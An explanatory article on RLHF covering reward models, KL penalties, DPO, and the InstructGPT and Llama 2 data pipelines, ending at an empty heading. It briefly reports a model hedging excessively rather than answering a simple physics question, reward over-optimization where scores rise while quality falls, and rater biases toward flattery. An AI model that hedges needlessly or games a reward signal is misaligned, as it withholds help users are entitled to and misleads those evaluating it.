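# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how raters correct a language model's interpretations, and what this costs beside automated data

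## How human raters correct a model's reading of a request

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Paid raters compare the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form, using people's choices between pairs of short video clips to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. OpenAI applied it to written instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a book-length introduction, lists it as one of three kinds of training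 that follow a model's initial training on web text, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

Human judgments cost far more than machine-generated labels or scores. Much of their value comes from correcting how the model interprets requests.

### What a text predictor does with a request

During pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. Its probabilities are adjusted to fit web text, and requests are treated like any other text. In Lambert's example, a model fresh from pretraining (a base model) may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, which might well respond to a request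 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of that kind.

Both continuations are valid as text prediction. Lists of questions, for example, are common on the web. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the problem to GPT-3's training objective. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word, but its users wanted it to carry out a task.

A model's *interpretation* of a request is what the model takes the request to ask for, judged by its answer rather than by what goes on inside the model. For example, if a user pastes a letter and writes "Can you look at this?", the model might proofread the letter (reading A) or explain what it means (reading B). A model that is good at both jobs can still do the one the user did not want.

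Base models already pick up a good deal about what speakers intend. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on short dialogues, each with two possible replies that were similar in content but different in manner. For example, one reply to "Are you going to the gym?" is a frank yes with an explanation, and the other is a joke that implies yes. Each model had to explain what the speaker meant by a reply and why someone might choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 then graded the explanations against references that GPT-4o had drafted and three annotators had approved.

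Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10. After training on example answers and then on comparisons, models generally scored 8 or more. In all six models that went through both stages, the version trained on comparisons won between 55% and 92% of head-to-head judgments against the version trained only on example answers. Training on example answers helped less consistently, and in the largest OLMo-2 model the base version beat the version trained on example answers 57% to 43%.

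One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the grader was a language model, although it agreed fairly well with human ratings on a subset. Another is that explaining a speaker's intention is a different skill from acting on it. The experiment also measures what comparisons add as training data, regardless of who or what made them, so it cannot show that human comparisons are better than machine-made ones.

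Still, the picture fits OpenAI's account, in which the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert roughly accepts this view for light training on top of a finished base model, but doubts it for the newest models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute. The view seems right for the letter, because the model can already proofread and explain, and training only needs to correct how it chooses between them.

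### Example answers

The standard procedure has three steps, and the first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data is different and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce replies and not users' questions. This training is enough for a model to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

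Example answers help less with the letter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good example answers are slow and expensive to write, that a fixed set of them does not adapt when the criteria change, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct response. A person who writes a proofread version of the letter as the example shows the model one acceptable reply, but not whether an explanation would have been nearly as good or a waste of the user's time.

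### From comparisons to a score

In the second step, raters see a prompt $x$ with two answers and choose the better one. (Some developers have them rank several answers, which then break down into pairs.) To turn these choices into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the score difference:

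$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the proofread letter scores 1.2 and the explanation scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the formula predicts that raters choose the proofread letter 73% of the time. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same 73%. As with chess ratings, only the difference between scores matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

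The reward model supplies these scores. Developers typically take a copy of the language model from the first step, remove the layer that outputs words, and put in a layer that outputs one number. They then fit it to a dataset $D$ of comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

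With the scores above, a vote for A adds a loss of 0.31, and a vote for B adds 1.31. The vote for B is more surprising, so it also pushes harder on the scores. Each vote for B narrows the gap with a push of 0.73, while each vote for A widens it with a push of 0.27. These pushes cancel when 73% of the votes go to A, so the gap settles at 1.0.

Since the prompt $x$ includes the pasted letter, the reward model doesn't have to score the same kind of response highest for every letter. It can learn to score explanations higher when the letter comes from a tax office, and proofreading higher when it is a job application. This is also how comparisons can change the language model's behavior on requests that no rater saw.

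The 27% who chose the explanation are more of a problem, because Bradley-Terry treats them as noise around a single scale that everyone shares. Some of their choices will be noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. But some of those raters may have pictured a different user, one who received the letter and could not understand it. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences between raters can bias the scores, and they list models that give each rater, or each kind of rater, separate parameters. They consider fitting such a model less difficult than deciding whether it should estimate an average preference, a group's preference or one person's.

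### Reinforcement learning with a brake

The third step uses these scores to train the language model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

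Left alone, this process would chase whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Training that raises the score while real quality falls has the name over-optimization, and the usual protection is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from the first step. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

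Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it follow the reward. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

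The best policy gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, so training samples answers and updates the model gradually instead.

We can calculate the optimal policy for the letter by hand if we assume that proofreading and explaining are the only two answers and that the reference model proofreads 40% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.4 \times e^{1.2} \approx 1.33$ for proofreading and $0.6 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.73$ for explaining, so the optimal policy proofreads about 64% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, it proofreads about 83% of the time.

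The policy stops at 64% proofreading, even though proofreading has the higher reward, because both answers then have the same reward after subtracting the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, proofreading's rise from 40% to 64% reduces its reward of 1.2 by $\log(0.64/0.40) \approx 0.48$, to 0.72. Explaining has become rarer than in the reference model, so its reward of 0.2 increases by about 0.52, also to 0.72. Moving further would not improve the full objective. A policy that always proofread would get $1.2 - \log(1/0.4) \approx 0.28$ on that objective, which is worse than the untouched reference model's 0.60.

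The formula implies that this kind of reinforcement learning reweights readings the reference model already produces. If the reference model proofread once in a thousand times, the same scores would raise that to about 3 in a thousand at $\beta = 1$. A reading with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. So the example answers in the first step have to teach the model to produce the right reading at least occasionally before comparisons can make it much more common.

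The other concerns $\beta$, which the developer, not the raters, chooses. If the reference model had been evenly split, $\beta = 1$ would have reproduced the raters' 73%, and $\beta = 0.5$ would have given 88%. Lowering $\beta$ further makes the model follow the majority almost every time, and the raters who wanted an explanation lose most of their influence. That may be fine if those raters misjudged the request, but if they had a different kind of user in mind, that user now gets the wrong answer more often.

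Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express an answer's reward as a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which compares the answer's probability under the optimal policy with its probability under the reference model. The other, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the score in the reward model's loss with the scaled log ratio and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's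 implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

### What a comparison adds to an example

Training on an example answer teaches the model to produce that text, token by token, and makes other answers less likely only as a side effect. In a comparison, a rater judges two whole answers, often the model's own, and marks one as worse, which is information an example answer doesn't provide. When a rater prefers the proofread letter to the explanation, the model gets direct evidence against a reading it would have given 60% of the time.

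Comparisons are also easier to make. According to *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the same book, a core intuition of the field is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were much more consistent when making comparisons than when giving absolute scores.

How clearly a comparison corrects an interpretation depends on how the two answers differ. If the two answers to the letter are equally well written and differ only in the task they perform, the rater's choice reflects which interpretation they prefer. If the proofread version is also longer and friendlier, the choice could reflect length or friendliness instead, and the reward model can't separate these explanations without other pairs in which the features vary independently. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for flattery among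 the known biases in such data, and warns that they pass easily into the final model.

A rater's vote also shows only which of the two answers on the screen is better, and both may be wrong or both right. The best reply to "Can you look at this?" might well be a short question about what the user wants. If neither answer asks that question, a vote for the one that proofreads doesn't show whether asking would have been better. The reward model will still score the question by extrapolating from other comparisons, and that score will influence the policy.

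The rater who judges the two answers is not the user who wrote the request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that raters who see only the prompt may infer a different intention from the one the user had. They asked raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which is sensible for data quality but also removes some of the requests on which a correction would be most useful. RLHF therefore teaches the model the raters' best guess at what the user meant. That guess is probably good for most requests, but the rater has little to go on when a user pastes a letter and writes only "look at this".

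### Who judges, and when

The formulas don't require a human rater, because the loss is computed from pairs with a winner and a loser, and a language model can also pick the winner. This is called AI feedback, or RLAIF. Sometimes no judge is needed. Lambert describes building a pair by asking a model for two poems about a goldfish, one in which every sentence must start with "g" and one without that requirement. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the request that includes the requirement. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the result and score the answer.

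Nor do the formulas fix when the judgments come in. A developer can collect them once, as a static dataset, or keep collecting them on the answers of the changing model. Renewal can be periodic, in rounds with new comparisons of answers from the latest model, or online, with an update to both reward model and policy after every small batch of judgments. The two choices are independent, which gives four combinations:

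| | Static dataset | Renewed judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **People judge** | Raters compare one batch of answers before training | Raters compare the latest model's answers, in rounds or continuously |
| **A model or program judges** | A model labels a fixed set of pairs once | A model or an automatic check judges new answers as training goes on |

In ordinary RLHF, the human data is static if the raters judged only answers from the first-step model. The reward model scores new answers throughout the third step, but those scores are predictions based on the old comparisons. DPO in its original form is also static, since Rafailov and colleagues train on a fixed set of comparisons and sample no answers from the policy during training.

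As training changes the model, it eventually gives answers unlike any in a fixed set of rater comparisons, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable. Lambert reports that developers tend to assume the best comparisons are between answers from the current model or a closely related one, but adds that the need for this is not well documented.

In an early test of timing, Christiano and colleagues (2017) compared feedback spread over the whole of training with feedback gathered only at the start. A program made the comparisons from the task's true score, so human error played no part. Early feedback alone still did badly. In the video game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on without end. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models. The Pong player started from random play and changed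 completely during training, while a language model starts from a competent reference model and a KL penalty keeps it close to that reference, so its old comparisons may stay useful for longer.

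## InstructGPT: labelers' judgments against ready-made datasets

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, researchers already had a cheaper way to teach language models to follow instructions. They took public datasets for standard language tasks, such as classifying texts or answering questions about a passage, added an instruction to each example and trained a model to imitate the answers. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are large collections of this kind that can be used without new human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to judge answers to customers' requests, then compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0.

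### What the raters did

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

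The raters ranked answers to prompts that came mostly from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI asked the raters to do their best to infer what each user wanted. In the guidelines for the final evaluation, it told them to favor answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had put it badly, and noted that "football" need not mean the American game. If an instruction was too confusing, a good answer would ask for clarification. In close calls, raters were to pick the answer they would rather get from an assistant helping them with the same task. This last rule comes close to replacing the user's intention with the rater's own taste, which is probably hard to avoid when the rater has only the prompt.

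Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it. One of these, "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task", comes closest to directly recording a wrong interpretation. Raters then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings. They used the yes-or-no answers to count errors, and raters reported failures to follow the correct instruction less often for InstructGPT than for GPT-3.

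### Where the human work went

OpenAI built a separate dataset for each training step, with about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts:

| Training step | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
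| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Raters wrote most of the prompts for the example answers, because GPT-3's early customers rarely sent it plain instructions. Many of the 13,000 prompts repeat one instruction with different worked examples, so the data contains fewer than 13,000 distinct instructions. When raters ranked answers, most of the prompts came from customers.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model rather than human labelers scored the policy's 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt. Most of the labelers' rankings covered answers from models at the supervised stage and only some covered answers from later policies, so the human data was close to a static dataset. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could keep alternating between new rankings and new training, as Meta later did for Llama 2.

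Rankings were a way to get more out of the raters' time. A rater who ranks $K$ answers also orders every pair among them, which makes

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. To rank nine answers, the rater reads the prompt once and each answer at least once. Showing the same 36 pairs separately would put 72 answers on the screen. Over the whole training set, the rankings yield somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which OpenAI dropped.

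These comparisons carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the choice between A and C adds nothing. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking yields 36 comparisons but carries at most as much information as about 18 independent yes-or-no judgments. The overlap also led to overfitting. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer turned up in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfit (it learned the particular training answers too closely) in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved compute because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

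### What the training achieved

In the main test, raters compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed none of the training data's prompts. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better when its prompt was preceded by well-chosen examples, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

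One published example shows the change in interpretation. The prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, none about a frog, while InstructGPT began the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the behavior but did not select among the outputs.

The researchers checked two possible sources of bias in the 85% figure. Customers had written the prompts for an instruction-following model, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The people judging the test had also produced the training data, but a separate group of raters who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These raters came from the same two vendors, though, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the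 wider public would prefer.

### What the FLAN and T0 comparison isolates

Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN 78% of the time, and to GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 79% of the time. All three models had 175 billion parameters. The FLAN and T0 versions each trained on about 900,000 examples, so the preference for InstructGPT can't be explained by it having more data.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also thought it was difficult to make public datasets as varied as real users' requests. OpenAI's announcement concluded only that the FLAN and T0 data did not fully represent how people use deployed models.

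Both reasons concern the prompts, and both could hold even if human comparisons were no better than imitation as a training signal. InstructGPT differed from its rivals in its prompts, the kind of answers it learned from and its training method, so we can't determine from the 78% how much each contributed. The rival data also came partly from people, who wrote the instructions in FLAN and made many of its underlying datasets, but they weren't responding to the requests that OpenAI's customers would later send.

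OpenAI's supervised model, which trained only on the raters' example answers, helps separate some of these effects. It learned by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did, but from different prompts and answers. Against this model, FLAN won 29.8% of the time and T0 26.8%, so about 13,000 examples made for the purpose worked better than some 900,000 ready-made ones. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the same model, and that gain came from the raters' comparisons and reinforcement learning. On this evidence, changing the data and changing the method helped by similar amounts.

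If one Bradley-Terry score per model explained all the judgments, we could multiply the odds for the two gains: $\frac{0.734}{0.266} \times \frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 6.5$. InstructGPT would then beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won only 78%. The models may have been good at different kinds of prompts, which a single score per model cannot represent.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ran a cleaner test of the data alone. They took one base model, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it by imitation on twelve datasets in turn. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Some of the results were:

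| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average answer, in tokens | Wins on open-ended requests | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | Existing datasets | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 |
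| ShareGPT | Various models, for real users' prompts | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

FLAN V2, a later version of FLAN, gave the best knowledge score of the twelve and the worst result on open-ended requests. Human authorship made no consistent difference, since people wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant. The two Alpaca datasets are the most informative pair, because both use instructions from Davinci-003 and differ mainly in which model wrote the answers. Better and longer answers raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%.

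Length may influence these judgments. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts correlated strongly with the number of different tokens a model produced. Length is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's result, where people were the judges and the example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' prompts and 88 for customers'.

### The bill

Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Together, the two stages used 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's original training, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A small InstructGPT also beat a far larger GPT-3, so the researchers argued that alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

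The InstructGPT paper reports that collecting the data and running the training cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but it gives no dollar figure for labor. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the labor at about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Spread over 40 raters, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work.

Some abilities also declined. On SQuADv2, a reading test, GPT-3 scored about 70 when given worked examples, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 52. In tests on the smallest model, even a KL penalty a hundred times the usual strength did not restore the lost scores. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning brought the SQuADv2 score back to 70, though some losses remained on other tests.

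### Whose intention the raters inferred

Raters marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. That probably understates how often the intention is unclear, because a prompt can look clear and still leave out something important. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models. About 18% lacked essential information, and 19% depended on opinion or personal values.

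They then gave evaluators some invented context, such as whether a person asking if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. With this context, human evaluators agreed with one another about 3 to 5 percentage points more often, and sometimes a different model won the comparison. Language models wrote the contexts, so the experiment shows how much judgments depend on missing information, not how often raters misjudge real users.

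*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) has more direct evidence, from people who rated their own conversations with a search assistant. It examines 33 conversations in which an outsider's rating differed from the user's by at least two points. The ratings differed mainly because users and outsiders had different patience with long or short answers. Outsiders also missed some signs of dissatisfaction, for instance with impolite or outdated replies. These 33 conversations were the worst disagreements, so they don't show how often outside raters go wrong.

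### Disagreement and single labels

OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to have made judgments more uniform. Most comparisons were still labeled by only one rater because of cost.

A rough calculation shows the risk of this saving. Suppose that every pair has a more popular answer, which each rater independently picks with probability $p$. Two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. A single label would then go against the more popular answer about one time in six. Taking the majority of three labels would reduce this to about one time in fourteen, but OpenAI could then have covered only a third as many prompts on the same budget. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the errors would be concentrated in the close ones.

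The reward model averages over many raters. When the researchers trained it on labels from four fifths of the raters, it predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, nearly as well as one rater's choice predicts another's. But with only one label per comparison, developers can't tell a careless choice from a sincere disagreement about what the user wanted.

Later work suggests that both are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Judging on someone else's behalf is also hard. Raters in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) judged which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, and agreed 65.1% of the time even with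 ties excluded. Some newer datasets include repeated labels, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which required three to five raters per sample.

### Errors that the raters did not correct

When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", InstructGPT said there was no clear answer, then offered several theories, including one it credited to experts. GPT-3 also accepted the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. If so, the remedy is to pay labelers for judgments on more such prompts.

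InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers traced this partly to their instructions, which told raters to reward a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may therefore have favored hedged answers, and the reward model learned the pattern. Collecting more labels per comparison would not fix this, because every rater would follow the same instruction.

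### What became of the example answers

Developers now get most of their example answers from other models. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert judges that synthetic data has "largely won" for this purpose, because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale. By his account, the approach became reliable only with GPT-4-class models, so OpenAI did not have this option in 2022. Developers have been slower to replace human comparisons. Academic studies often find that AI judgments perform about as well, but Lambert reports that leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

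## Llama 2: collecting new comparisons every week

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons covered answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. For Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of a language model Meta released in July 2023, raters instead delivered new comparisons every week while the model was changing. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches and five successive versions of the chat model. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer renewing human feedback over time.

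### Why Meta stopped buying written answers

Meta began with example answers, as OpenAI had. It first used public instruction datasets, then got better results by replacing millions of those examples with several thousand carefully written ones from its own vendors. It stopped collecting example answers at 27,540. The researchers had checked 180 examples by hand, a small sample for such a decision, and found that the model's answers were often as good as the raters' own.

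Meta spent the money on comparisons instead, and collected about 51 of them for every written example. Many of the researchers had at first preferred written examples, because each one carries more information. But raters vary a lot in how well they write. A model that imitates them learns their careless answers along with the good ones, and it can't learn to write better than the best of them. Touvron and colleagues argue that comparisons reduce both problems.

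### One round of the cycle

Each round started with a Llama 2 rater writing a prompt, so the rater knew what the request meant, whereas OpenAI's raters had to guess what a customer meant. Having raters write the prompts removes one source of wrong corrections. But people paid to invent requests may not ask for what real users ask for, and Meta used no data from its own users.

The rater then had to choose between two answers. To make them less alike, Meta took the answers from two variants of the model, with different settings for randomness in word choice. The rater also graded the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta had raters compare pairs, rather than produce longer rankings as OpenAI's did, mainly to get more varied prompts. Raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and Meta trained a reward model for each.

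Next, Meta retrained the reward models with the new batch included. It used the grades by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In one variant, $m$ was 1 for "significantly better" and fell in steps of a third to 0 for "negligibly better". If the proofread letter already scores 1.0 above the explanation, a vote for the letter without $m$ gives a loss of 0.31 and a push of 0.27 to widen the gap. If the rater called the letter significantly better, $m$ raises the loss to 0.69 and the push to 0.50, so training separates the two scores further. This variant raised accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% on helpfulness comparisons and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest ones.

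Meta then used the reward models to train a new chat model. The early versions used only rejection sampling, in which the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the one with the highest score, and the next version was trained to imitate those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning with examples written by a model. Meta added PPO toward the end.

In the next round, raters compared answers from the new model. Meta included answers from the previous version too, so the comparisons it was already paying for also showed whether the new version was better. There were 14 batches of comparisons but only five versions of the chat model, so most batches did not lead to a new version, which makes this periodic rather than online RLHF.

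### Reward model drift

Meta kept collecting comparisons because of reward model drift, in which a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model's answers move away from the ones the reward model was trained on. For example, in the early comparisons, one answer might usually proofread the letter while the other wrongly explains it, and the reward model learns to tell these apart. Once the chat model almost always proofreads when it should, raters are choosing between two proofread letters, one of which has lost the writer's tone. The old comparisons contain few such pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are not much better than guesses.

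A later Meta project measured the effect. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained its reward model four times in late 2024, each time on all the comparisons collected so far, and tested each version on every batch. The table gives the share of raters' choices that each version predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

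| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on a batch collected less than a month later. On a second kind of data, taken from raters' own chats with the language model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing at random.

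The earlier reward models were missing information that the new comparisons supplied. If they had done worse on later choices only because two good answers are harder to tell apart, retrained reward models should also have done worse, but each one scored at least 72% on its newest batch. Some of the missing information may have concerned things other than the chat model's answers, because the product and its users' conversations were changing too.

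Old comparisons remain useful as the model changes, though they lose some value. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a large reward model in place of human raters. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than training on the newest round alone. Most of this advantage disappeared when they sampled from all rounds but used only as many comparisons as one round contained, so the old comparisons seem to have helped mainly by adding more data. The gap between the trained reward model and the simulated rater narrowed over the rounds, with smaller gains after the third. The language models were very small and the simulated rater lacked a person's inconsistency, so gains may not shrink at the same point for a commercial model.

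Meta's practice with Llama 2 fits this result. Meta kept its old batches of comparisons, and even public comparisons of other models' answers, because it saw no harm from them.

### What 1.4 million comparisons bought

The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The total was 1,418,091, and four fifths of it came from the second half of the period, as Meta took on more raters and they got faster. The final reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how clear the rater's preference was:

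| Rater's grade for the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model, on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An average of 63% seems low for so much labor, although GPT-4 scored only 58.6% on the same helpfulness comparisons. For correcting interpretations, the top row probably matters more than the average, because raters should usually have a clear preference when one answer does the task and the other does a different one.

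Noise in the raters' choices also lowers the reward model's measured accuracy. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair. Training raised the reward model's agreement with one randomly picked rater from 59% to at most 60%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Reward models trained on one random label per pair did just as well on these unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous pairs. So a developer that pays for one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did, may lose little in training, but it needs repeated labels to see whether the training worked. The raters were judging how engaging an answer was, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

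The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising with both more data and larger models when Meta stopped collecting comparisons. Touvron and colleagues took this as a sign that more annotation would have improved accuracy further. Part of the rise may have come from having newer data rather than more of it, because the test set included 1,000 comparisons from every batch, and each new week of training data matched a part of the test set that earlier data had not.

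Individual comparisons became less informative as the chat model improved. Raters graded more of their choices as "negligibly better" or "unsure." Meta responded by asking for harder prompts and longer conversations, which also take more of a rater's time.

The third version of Llama 2-Chat was the first to score higher than ChatGPT on the reward models. Human raters judged the two to be much closer. In about 4,000 comparisons with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. None of the prompts involved code or reasoning. We can't tell from these results how much collecting new comparisons every week contributed, because the amount of data was growing at the same time.

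### Lost rhymes and forgotten instructions

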